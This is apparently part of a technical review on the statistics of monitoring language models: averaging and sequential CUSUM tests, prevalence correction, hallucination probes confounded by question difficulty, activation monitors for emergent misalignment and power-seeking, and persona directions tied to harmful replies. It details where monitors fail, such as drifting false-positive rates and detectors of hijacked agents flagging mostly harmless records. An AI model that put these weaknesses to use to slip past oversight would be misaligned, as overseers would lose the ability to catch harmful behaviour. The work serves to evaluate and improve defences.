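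Psychologists found the same pattern in people. Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that personality traits predict single acts only weakly, and Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that averages over many occasions are much more predictable. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the size of the improvement. If behaviour on two single occasions correlates at $r$, two averages over $n$ occasions each correlate at

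$$r_n = \frac{n r}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.2$ and 20 occasions, $r_n$ is 0.83.

A monitor's averages can be just as stable when it isn't measuring the problem. With $\rho = 0.1$, the averages of two separate batches of 50 replies from the same unit correlate at 0.85, even if every unit in the data is harmless. A deployer who sees the same chatbots at the top of the list every week can conclude that the chatbots differ in some way, but the difference may only be their subject matter.

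### Rare signals

So far, every reply from a bad unit has carried the same small signal. Many problems are patchier than that, and a faulty model may behave normally most of the time. If only a share $q$ of a bad unit's replies carry the signal, the average shifts by $q\delta$ instead of $\delta$, and

$$\text{AUROC}_n \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}\;\frac{q\,\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

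To make up for the factor $q$, the effective sample size has to grow by a factor of $1/q^2$. If 5% of replies carry the signal, an AUROC of 0.96 takes 20,000 independent replies per unit instead of 50, which is 400 times as many. If the scores are correlated, that AUROC may be impossible to reach, however many replies are averaged. With $\rho = 0.1$, the highest achievable AUROC falls from 0.79 when every reply carries the signal to 0.52 when 5% do, which is barely better than guessing.

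When a signal is rare but strong, it is better to count high scores. Suppose that one in 20 of a bad unit's replies scores three standard deviations higher than usual and the rest look normal. Over 100 independent replies, the bad unit's average rises by only 0.15 standard deviations, and averages separate the two kinds of unit with an AUROC of 0.83. Now set a cutoff that 1% of a good unit's scores exceed, and count the scores above it. A good unit has one such score on average and a bad unit has 4.7, and the AUROC of the count is 0.95. The count does better because it ignores the ordinary ups and downs of the other 95 replies. (Treating any single high score as an alarm is a different rule, under which false alarms build up with every reply.)

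Counting works badly if the affected replies don't stand out. With the weak signal from before, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations, counting scores above the same cutoff takes about ten times as many replies as averaging to reach the same AUROC, because counting discards nearly all the information in a weak signal. A deployer who doesn't know how strongly a problem affects the scores should try both methods on units whose status is known.

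A count of scores above a cutoff also has its own effective sample size. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that it depends on a different correlation, which measures how much scores from the same group tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff. In one collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows with the cutoff at the median and about 621 with it at the 95th percentile. If scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the correlation for the cutoff is 0.32 at the 90th percentile and 0.18 at the 99th. Clustering may therefore reduce the effective sample size less for a count of very high scores than for a mean.

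Conversely, high scores can cluster within groups even when the raw scores are almost uncorrelated, so checking only the raw scores can miss the clustering. Noonan scored 11,873 reading questions with a question-answering model and grouped them by paragraph. Within paragraphs, the raw scores had a correlation of about zero (−0.003), but the indicator for being in the top tenth had a correlation of 0.064. With 50 scores per group, a correlation of 0.064 would cut the effective sample size to 12.

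### Sequential tests

A fixed number of replies suits an audit. When a unit is in constant use, the deployer would rather hear soon after something goes wrong, and a sequential test allows this by updating its verdict with each new score. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + s_t - k), \qquad G_0 = 0$$

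The alarm goes off when the total $G_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The constant $k$ lies between the average scores of good and bad units, so the total tends to fall while the unit is good and rise once it turns bad. Because the total never drops below zero, a long good record can't offset later problems.

For example, take $k = 0.5$ and $h = 1.5$. Scores of 0.2, 1.0, 0.9, −0.3, 1.4 and 1.2 give totals of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 1.0 and 1.7, and the alarm goes off at the sixth score. A single score would have needed to be 2.0 to set off the alarm alone, and none of the six was that high.

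The same test works for units of different sizes. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) runs it over the tokens of one prompt to detect a lasting rise in the model's uncertainty about the next token while ignoring brief spikes. *SafeDream* (2026) runs it over the turns of one conversation, because an attacker who spreads a request over many turns may leave only a weak trace in each. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) runs it over the answers from each company that hosts an open model, to catch a host that passed an earlier check but has since got worse.

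Like averaging, CUSUM needs many more scores to detect a smaller shift. In the version with the strongest guarantees, each step adds the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the score is for a bad unit than for a good one. The expected delay before an alarm is roughly $h$ divided by the average step after the change. For normally distributed scores, that average step is $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$, so halving the shift makes the delay four times as long.

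The system for watching hosts uses $h = \log 100$. With our shift of 0.36 standard deviations, that gives a delay of about 72 replies. But this threshold guarantees only that false alarms are at least 100 replies apart on average, and most deployers would find a false alarm every 100 replies intolerable. Raising the guarantee to 10,000 replies doubles the delay. If only 5% of replies contain the weak signal, both delays are about 400 times as long.

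Correlation also undermines the guarantees. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a related test to tokens and acknowledges that its formal limit on false alarms may not hold on real text, because each token's score depends on what came before. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists things that can change after a model's release, including the prompts, the users, the retrieved documents and the model itself. In the averaging model, a lasting rise in $c$ looks exactly like a rise in $\theta$. For example, a week of news about a poisoning could set off an alarm even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

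### Putting the same questions to every unit

A deployer who can query the units directly can avoid most of these difficulties by putting the same questions to all of them. The content effect of each question is then the same for every unit, and it drops out when we subtract one average from another:

$$\bar s_u - \bar s_v = (\theta_u - \theta_v) + (\bar\varepsilon_u - \bar\varepsilon_v)$$

The example with $\rho = 0.1$ shows how much this helps if a single score has variance 1, with 0.1 from content that a unit's prompts share, 0.4 from content that differs between those prompts, and 0.5 from noise. With 50 prompts per unit from ordinary traffic, the AUROC is 0.77, as before. With the same 50 questions for every unit, only the noise is left, and the AUROC is 0.99. This is higher than the 0.96 from 50 independent prompts because the differences between single prompts cancel as well. The cancellation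 is complete only if each question raises every unit's score by the same amount. A question that affects one model more than another leaves a remainder, which shrinks only as the number of questions grows.

Ordinary benchmarks show a similar gain. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated the smallest difference in accuracy between two typical models that 164 programming problems can establish. It is 11 percentage points if the analysis treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, and 8 if it compares the models problem by problem. Also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging helps this much because most of the variation left after the problem-by-problem comparison removes content effects is noise. It helps less in estimating one model's overall level, because more answers don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing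 only 164 problems.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built an activation monitor on this principle in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They wanted to catch emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Every ten training steps, they ran the same 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations at the last prompt token, and projected the average onto seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. The monitor used the changes in these seven numbers since the start of training to predict the share of misaligned answers, and it flagged the model if the prediction exceeded 6%.

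On three datasets not used to build it, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved stages of training) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. The prompts were harmless and the monitor was not given any replies, so the score could only reflect the model itself. However, the evidence is weaker than the number of checkpoints suggests, because all 468 came from 36 training runs, and 13 checkpoints from one run are far from independent.

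Using the same questions removes the effect of content but leaves every other difference between the units. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied Nghiem and colleagues' code to models fine-tuned on 6,000 medical answers, with the harmful share varying from 0 to 100%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the power-seeking reading rose steadily with the harmful share. But training on correct advice alone also raised the reading, without making the model's behaviour any less aligned, and the harmful content added a further shift only about half as large. A deployer who compared the fine-tuned model only with the original would have seen a large shift and might have blamed the wrong cause. Kaplan's remedy is to compare the fine-tuned model with one trained on matched harmless data.

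More test prompts would not have helped much. Resampling the prompts changed Kaplan's readings by only 1 to 3%, but two training runs on the same harmful data with different random seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. In the averaging model, this variation belongs to the unit, here the trained model, so error bars computed from the prompts alone leave it out.

An average reading can also reflect a real change in a model that doesn't show in its replies under the default setting. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, the power-seeking reading had made 71% of its full shift. Yet with step-by-step reasoning on, as it is by default, the model passed up chances to gain resources or influence at a rate within 3 percentage points of the version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, which is how Kaplan took the activation readings, it did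 so 30 points less often.

Measuring rare behaviour takes many replies, even with fixed questions. Kaplan calculates that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Replies to paraphrases of the same question aren't fully independent. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question, and the correlation among them multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the same problem with attack prompts written from templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

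The approach suits models and system prompts, which a deployer can question at will. It doesn't suit users, who choose their own questions.

### Estimating a rate across all traffic

Sometimes a deployer only needs to know what share of conversations are bad, not which ones. The share that the monitor flags is a poor estimate, because it counts false alarms along with hits. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) derives a correction for medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers. The correction works the same way for an activation monitor.

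Let $\pi$ be the true rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The monitor flags a share $d$ of the bad conversations and a share $f$ of the rest, so the flagged share is

$$p = d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p - f}{d - f}$$

Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, and flags 6.1% of conversations. The estimated share of bad conversations is (0.061 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or 2%. Of every 1,000 conversations, 20 are bad and the monitor flags 12 of them, along with 49 of the 980 good ones. Only 12 of the 61 flagged conversations are bad, so a deployer who knows the overall rate would still be wrong about 80% of the time when acting on a single flag.

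Real monitors can do worse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one with an AUROC of 0.879, at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of the agents' task records contained an attack, only 7.6% of the records the monitor flagged contained one.

The estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate drifts from 5% to 6% while 2% of conversations are still bad, the monitor flags 7.08% of them. A deployer who uses the old 5% in the formula gets an estimate of 3.8%, nearly double the true rate. If the false positive rate falls to 4% instead, the estimate is 0.2%. If it falls to 3%, the flagged share is below 5% and the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets negative estimates to zero.

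When the problem is rare, errors in the detection rate matter much less than errors in the false positive rate. A fall in the detection rate from 60% to 50% would lower the estimate only from 2% to 1.6%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which estimates how much content on a platform breaks its rules, likewise finds that the false positive rate dominates the error for rare violations.

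The false positive rate can change even if the monitor stays the same. The detector of hijacked agents flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless records but 38.7% of harmless ones chosen to be hard. If hard cases rose from none of the harmless traffic to a tenth, its false positive rate would rise from 11.8% to 14.5%. Lee and colleagues point out that the correction, unlike rival methods, stays unbiased when the test data differ from the calibration data. That holds if only the share of bad cases changes, but not if the harmless cases become harder, because then the error rates change too.

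Even without drift, someone has to estimate the error rates from labelled examples. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. For this monitor, with 1,000 labelled harmless conversations, the formula gives a 95% interval of about ±2.4 percentage points around the estimate of 2%, however much traffic the monitor has scored. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 points would take about 23,000 such conversations. Labelling a random sample of traffic and counting the bad conversations would achieve the same precision with about 3,000 labels and no monitor.

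The correction can also fail completely. It divides by $d - f$, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the monitor flags bad and good cases at similar rates. If the monitor never flags anything, no formula can recover the true rate from its output. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that flagged nothing in one set of faulty conversations.

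The monitor is more useful for tracking changes from week to week. If the false positive rate stays constant, an error in measuring it has almost no effect on the difference between two weeks. A rise in flags from 6.1% to 7.08% then means the true rate of harm rose by 1.8 percentage points. The same rise could also come from the false positive rate drifting from 5% to 6%, but a deployer can tell the two apart by reading some of the new flags. About 64 of 200 flagged conversations should be harmful if harm has increased, compared with about 34 if only the false positive rate has drifted.

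## Hallucination monitors: hard questions or wrong answers

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Models hallucinate far more on some questions than on others. For example, most can name the capital of France, but few can name the second mayor of a small town. A probe trained on right and wrong answers may therefore learn to recognise obscure questions rather than wrong answers. Its pooled AUROC would still be high, but it couldn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

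Like Miftakhova and Zaytsev's probe, other probes that read only the question have done well. *DRIFT* (2026) compares probes that read the question with probes that read the answer, on four sets of questions. For LLaMA 2 Chat 7B, the question probes had AUROCs of 71 to 82 (on a scale of 100), only 2 to 7 points below the answer probes. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the last prompt token predicted whether the model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

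These results show how well a monitor could score by recognising hard questions, but a probe that reads the answer might not work that way. It might get a similar score by detecting the errors themselves.

### What the question gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) divides the information in a model's activations into two parts. Question-side information, such as the question's subject or whether it offers a choice of two answers, is the same whichever model reads the question. Model-side information is specific to the model, mainly whether it knows the answer.

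A probe can predict errors from information about the question alone in several ways. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, so the question's subject predicts the error rate. A model that guesses on a question with two options has a 50% chance of being right. Some questions have several right answers, but the answer key lists only one. The key for Daniel Bernoulli's field, for instance, lists only "physics", so a model that gives another of his fields is marked wrong. A probe can raise its score by learning which subjects have faulty keys.

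Nobody can list all such cues, so Seo and colleagues estimate their total effect with a measure they call the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. They first have LLaMA-3-8B answer the questions and mark each answer right or wrong. Then they give the same questions to sBERT, a small model that turns a sentence into a vector, and train a classifier on those vectors to predict whether LLaMA was right. With 22.7 million parameters, sBERT has room for very little factual knowledge, and the classifier never sees LLaMA's activations. Its AUROC is the AQE. Subtracting it from the AUROC of a probe on LLaMA's activations gives a rough figure for the model-side part:

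$$\text{model-side part} \approx \text{AUROC}_{\text{activations}} - \text{AQE}$$

On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the AQE was 82.6 and the probe on LLaMA's activations reached 88.8, only about 6 points higher. ParaRel is an extreme case because LLaMA's share of correct answers was close to 0 or 1 in many subject areas. The AQE was 70.1 on HotpotQA and 66.7 on Mintaka, still well above the 50 expected from guessing.

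Seo and colleagues then split ParaRel so that the test questions covered subjects absent from the training questions. The AQE dropped to 57.6 and the probe to 70.3, widening the difference to about 13 points. More than 18 points of the original AUROC had depended on familiar subjects. A much simpler signal did slightly better than the probe on the new subjects, with an AUROC of 73.1. This signal was the probability LLaMA gave to its most likely first tokens when told to answer in one word.

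The subtraction is only approximate. AUROCs aren't additive, and the two kinds of information overlap, since obscure facts are also the ones a model is least likely to know. sBERT may also miss subtle cues in a question, which would make the AQE too low.

Seo and colleagues also took every reading before the model wrote its answer, so even the model-side part can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

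A detector can also rely on a cue cruder than the subject of a question, such as the type of task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines scores on RAGTruth, a collection of answers to questions, summaries and texts written from structured data, all of which should stick to supplied material. For LLaMA-2 7B, human annotators had found hallucinations in 86% of the texts written from data, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. ReDeEP, a leading detector, had an AUROC of 0.732 on the whole collection, but 0.636 on answers, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on texts written from data. A rule that flags every text written from data and nothing else scored 0.712 on the whole collection. This rule is easy to learn from activations, because the data are in JSON, a distinctive format that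 a linear probe recognised without error.

An easy safeguard is to run a classifier that uses only the text and measure how much the monitor outperforms it. *PARALLAX* (2026) applies this check to every detector with an AUROC above 0.85, and treats a lead of less than 0.05 over the text classifier as a sign of a possible artefact.

### Ten replies to each question

The direct way to separate hard questions from wrong answers is to compare replies to the same question. Sharma and colleagues did this in October 2026 for three detectors that score each reply. HARP scores every token from its last-layer activations and keeps the highest score. ACT-ViT arranges a reply's activations by layer and token, like the pixels of an image, and processes them with a type of network designed for images. LOTUS, which Sharma and colleagues developed, compresses activations from nine layers.

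They sampled ten replies to each question from Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They trained on 75% of the questions that the model had answered correctly at least once, keeping all ten replies to a question together. They tested on the other 25%, plus all the questions that the model had got wrong all ten times. The table gives AUROCs on a scale of 100, averaged over five random splits.

| Model and detector | TruthfulQA, pooled | TruthfulQA, within question | TyDiQA-GP, pooled | TyDiQA-GP, within question |
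|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HARP | 77.5 | 67.8 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Qwen, ACT-ViT | 85.4 | 78.5 | 82.8 | 81.9 |
| Qwen, LOTUS | 87.8 | 82.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| LLaMA, HARP | 79.6 | 67.8 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| LLaMA, ACT-ViT | 89.1 | 83.5 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| LLaMA, LOTUS | 89.2 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 81.3 |

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every detector scores 6 to 12 points lower within questions than on the pooled data, and HARP drops the most. But all the within-question scores are far above the chance level of 50, so the detectors can't only be recognising hard questions. With Qwen, LOTUS keeps about 85% of its lead over chance, and HARP about 65%. Some of the drop may also come from questions the model always got wrong, which count only in the pooled score.

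On TyDiQA-GP the difference nearly disappears, and the within-question figure is higher in four of the six rows. This is probably because each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, so errors depend less on which facts the model knows and more on whether a particular reply agrees with the passage. The questions differ less in difficulty, and the activations of the reply can reflect a comparison with the passage.

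Another result from the same study fits this explanation. Sharma and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer of Qwen and on the embeddings, the vectors for each token before any layer has processed it. The embeddings of a reply reflect only the words it contains, not the question or passage. On TruthfulQA they gave a pooled AUROC of 82.3, not far below the best layer's 87.9. On TyDiQA-GP they gave 77.3, against 89.0 for the best layer. The model's processing therefore adds about twice as much on TyDiQA-GP, where there is a passage to compare the reply with.

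A within-question AUROC can be higher than a pooled one because questions can shift a monitor's scores for reasons unrelated to errors, which adds noise when replies to different questions are compared. For example, if scores are normally distributed and wrong answers score 1.5 standard deviations higher than right answers to the same question, the within-question AUROC is $\Phi(1.5/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.86. If the questions' average scores also vary randomly by one standard deviation, the pooled AUROC falls to $\Phi(1.5/2)$, or 0.77.

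*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely Llama 3.1-8B's activations spread out for each of a set of template answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and counting. This score separated right answers from badly wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 for multiplication, 0.69 for history and 0.53 for counting. When the three subjects were pooled, the AUROC was only 0.57, because typical scores differ between subjects.

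To address this, they compared each answer with six altered copies, made by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5 to the number in the answer. They subtracted the copies' average score from the original's and divided by a measure of the spread of the copies' scores. This cancels whatever the answer shares with its copies, including the question. For the smallest errors, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.96. The method needs seven readings instead of one, and someone has to know which words to alter and how, which is easy for a number in a template but much harder for a paragraph of medical advice.

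A good within-question score still leaves some doubt about what the detector has learned. Sharma and colleagues marked a reply as correct if its wording was close enough to a reference answer. A true reply that adds an unnecessary sentence could therefore count as a hallucination, and a detector could score well by detecting the extra words. Their labels agreed with those of HARP's developers over 99% of the time, but both sets depend on similarity to the reference.

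### Questions that leak into training

Splitting replies at random, which greatly raised HARP's score in the earlier example, inflated the scores of all three detectors on every set of questions. ACT-ViT gained 0.8 to 5.3 points of pooled AUROC, and LOTUS gained 2.4 to 11.9. LOTUS gained least on TriviaQA, by far the largest set, with nearly 10,000 questions.

Leakage also changed which detector scored higher. On TyDiQA-GP with Qwen, HARP was 2.9 points behind ACT-ViT when the training and test sets shared no questions, but 4.9 points ahead when replies were split at random. A developer relying on the random split would have picked the detector that is worse on new questions.

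### Errors that show before the answer

A monitor that stops a reply partway has to detect trouble before the model finishes. Kirin's probe was meant to do this on Ouro-RLTT, a "looped" model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. An earlier version of the test cut each reply to a logic puzzle just before the line marked "final answer". But in one set of puzzles, 56% of the replies had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been using an answer already in the text. The 48-token version avoids this problem by also leaving out replies that had already given an answer by that point.

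The probe's 0.758 across questions looks impressive beside the 0.515 from the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote. Much of the difference came from the puzzles, though. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, Kirin combined token confidence with six simple facts about each puzzle, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. This combination scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Adding the activations to the simple facts raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. (One of the six facts was which option is correct. Nobody would know that in practice, so the combination is a control and not a usable monitor.)

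The 73 same-puzzle pairs came from this second set. The probe ranked 74% of them correctly (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with only 52% for the simple facts and token confidence. So the first 48 tokens contain some sign of the coming error. But a classifier that only counted words in the visible text ranked 75% of the same pairs correctly, so reading activations gave no advantage over reading the words.

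Kirin also found that the wrong reply reached its answer sooner in most pairs, which may explain the result, since the probe may be detecting early answers. Across all 237 pairs in the second set, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong reply answered first and 52% of the time otherwise. Detecting early answers would be useful for these puzzles, but there is little reason to expect it to work elsewhere. The probe was right in 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics problems, and in 57% of 102 pairs on another version of the same model. The intervals for both results include chance.

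An error in a model's reasoning doesn't always produce a wrong answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares runs in which researchers inserted an error with clean runs of the same problems. With Llama-3.2-3B, a probe detected the inserted error with an AUROC of 0.985, but its AUROC for predicting whether the error turned a right final answer into a wrong one was 0.49, about chance. A deployer who relied on the first figure and blocked the replies the probe flagged would block many with correct final answers.

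### Programs that pass and programs that fail

Code is a good place to test monitors because running a program shows clearly whether it works. The same split between hard problems and wrong answers appears there. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared six ways to predict whether a program is correct without running it. They trained predictors on one benchmark and tested them on another, switching between algorithmic puzzles and practical tasks that use software libraries. The predictors still worked fairly well on the new benchmark, but mostly because they recognised problems on which the model tends to fail. They had limited success in ranking different programs for the same problem, which is what a developer would need to pick the best of several.

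In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared only programs for the same problem. They used six diffusion models, which write code by filling in masked text over several rounds. Their probe is the average activation for passing programs minus the average for failing ones. In the follow-up tests, they first subtracted each problem's average activation so that the direction couldn't come from differences between problems. The best within-problem AUROCs ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across the six models.

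Passing and failing programs might differ in style, so Miglani and colleagues also made tiny changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=". The probe for one model, DiffuCoder, still separated working from broken versions, with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks. This is some of the better evidence that a probe can respond to an error itself, because the two versions are nearly identical and answer the same problem.

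However, the model's own confidence did about as well as the probe. For DiffuCoder, the probe had a within-problem AUROC of 0.842 and the best confidence measure had 0.838, on only 19 problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes code in the usual order, the probe had 0.677 and confidence had 0.703, on 56 problems. The probe also had an unfair advantage, because Miglani and colleagues chose its best layer using the same data they used to score it.

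Confidence also competes well with activation probes outside programming. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that confidence detected hallucinations better than the probes in every model tested with more than 410 million parameters. The probes' advantage was that they could give a warning before the model had written anything.

Monitoring a model's confidence misses the wrong answers it gives with high confidence, and probes can help catch these. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests three families of models on questions about financial reports and analyses their high-confidence answers separately. On those answers, probes beat the best signal from the model's output by 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC. But a probe that read only the activations from before the answer recovered most of that lead, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73. That probe must have relied on recognising risky questions, so the result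 is weak evidence that probes can tell a confident wrong answer from a confident right answer to the same question.

### Invented names and dates inside one reply

A long reply can mix true and false statements, and a monitor that scores each token can try to find the false ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. A real date and an invented one in the same reply share a prompt, so recognising hard questions doesn't help a monitor tell them apart.

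They had models write long, detailed replies, then used another model with web search to mark each entity as supported or not. A probe gives every token $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to an invented entity, and an entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. Training minimises

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_s \ell\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

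where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $s$ runs over the marked entities, and $y$ is 1 for invented and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest, because most tokens in a reply belong to no entity. The first sum judges every token. The second asks only that one token of an invented entity score high, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, which gradually shifts the emphasis to the second sum.

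The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The stronger version of the probe also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The last column shows the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty.

| Test set | Linear probe, AUROC | Detection rate at 10% false positives | Probe with LoRA, AUROC | Detection rate at 10% false positives | Best uncertainty measure, AUROC |
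|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long replies) | 0.87 | 65% | 0.90 | 72% | 0.71 |
| HealthBench (long medical replies) | 0.87 | 65% | 0.91 | 71% | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.95 | 86% | 0.98 | 95% | 0.84 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.86 | 69% | 0.88 | 65% | 0.79 |

For long replies, these probes do far better than the uncertainty measures, the reverse of the pattern in code. But the AUROC pools entities from all the replies, so part of it may come from obscure topics on which the model invents almost everything, or from kinds of entity, such as citations, that models invent more often. The TriviaQA and MATH rows have one score per reply, so they don't rule out that the probes detect hard questions rather than wrong answers. The labels are also noisy. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling method caught 81% of them and wrongly marked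 16% of the unchanged entities. Looking for invented entities also misses errors such as a false claim about how two real people are related.

The probes worked well on some kinds of new data. The training set contained no medical prompts from HealthBench, yet the scores there match those on LongFact. On short answers, probes trained on long replies scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on short answers. On long replies, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below those trained on long replies, so training on trivia questions, though cheaper, doesn't prepare a probe for long replies. Probes also worked on text written by other models, usually scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of their result on their own model's text. This suggests that they rely mostly on information in the text that any well-informed reader could use, and little on internal signs of uncertainty in the model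 that wrote it.

Other hallucination detectors have failed on new data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations for RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, another set of questions with passages. A logistic regression that had scored 0.795 on RAGTruth scored 0.514 on SQuAD, and ReDeEP scored 0.516. The training data may explain the difference from Obeso and colleagues' results. In RAGTruth the type of task predicts the label, so a classifier can learn to recognize the task, which doesn't help on other data. The long replies that Obeso and colleagues used mix true and invented entities, so the prompt predicts the label much less well. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also differ in their models and in what they count as a hallucination.

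Obeso and colleagues tested their probes as a live safeguard on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Whenever a token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped and declined to answer. Recognising a hard question is enough here, because the system doesn't try again after declining. Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With it, the model was right more often when it answered, but reducing hallucinations by a worthwhile amount meant losing about half of the correct answers.

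## Persona and trait monitors: the context or the single reply

Persona vectors and similar trait directions come from comparing replies under different system prompts, so their scores should vary more with the context (the system prompt and the conversation so far) than with the single reply. A hallucination detector, by contrast, can be trained on right and wrong answers to the same question.

### What averaging leaves in a trait direction

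Suppose $h_{zqj}$ is the average activation over the tokens of reply $j$ to question $q$ under system prompt $z$. We can split it into four parts:

$$h_{zqj} = m + a_z + b_q + e_{zqj}$$

Here $m$ is the overall mean, $a_z$ is the effect of the system prompt, $b_q$ is the effect of the question, and $e_{zqj}$ is what differs between repeated replies to the same prompt. When researchers subtract the two averages that make up a persona vector, $m$ and $b_q$ cancel because both sets of system prompts come with the same questions, and $e$ averages out to nearly zero. This leaves the difference between the average effects of the two sets of system prompts:

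$$v \approx \bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}$$

$e$ contains whatever makes one reply more sycophantic than another reply to the same prompt, and averaging removes most of it. Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 replies for each role, from five system prompts and 240 questions. If all of them passed the filtering, averaging would shrink $e$ by a factor of about 35.

The projection of a new reply onto $v$ has the same four parts. The part from $a_z$ tends to be large because $v$ points along a difference between system prompts. Only the part from $e$ can distinguish two replies to the same prompt, and the method does not ensure that this part increases with the trait.

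$e$ may rise anyway, because trait directions affect behaviour as well as correlating with it. Lu and colleagues found that pushing a model's activations towards its usual assistant character reduced harmful replies. If a model moves along the same direction when it slips into flattery halfway through a reply, $e$ will rise, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

Lu and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in ordinary activations is related to persona. They took the main directions along which their role vectors differ. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 of these directions were enough to explain 70% of the differences between roles. Across 18,777 replies from real chats, the directions explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. They think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

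A direction can make a good monitor even if it explains little of the total variance, because the monitor uses only that direction. A larger concern is that the persona directions explain 19% to 34% of the variance, which is a lot for a few directions out of thousands. Most replies in ordinary chats presumably come from the usual assistant character, so much of the variation along these directions is probably due to topic and tone.

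### The Assistant Axis and harmful replies

In a test with 2,750 role-play openings, Lu and colleagues used the projection onto the Assistant Axis as the score. The axis is the model's average activation in its default character minus its average activation across the roles it fully played. This score correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of harmful replies after each opening.

The outcome in this test is a rate for each opening, based on 440 replies. Chance moves that rate by only about two percentage points, which is too little to explain why the correlation isn't higher. Squaring the correlations shows that the score accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in rates between openings. Most of the rest must come from differences that distance from the assistant doesn't capture, such as the difference between an angel and a demon.

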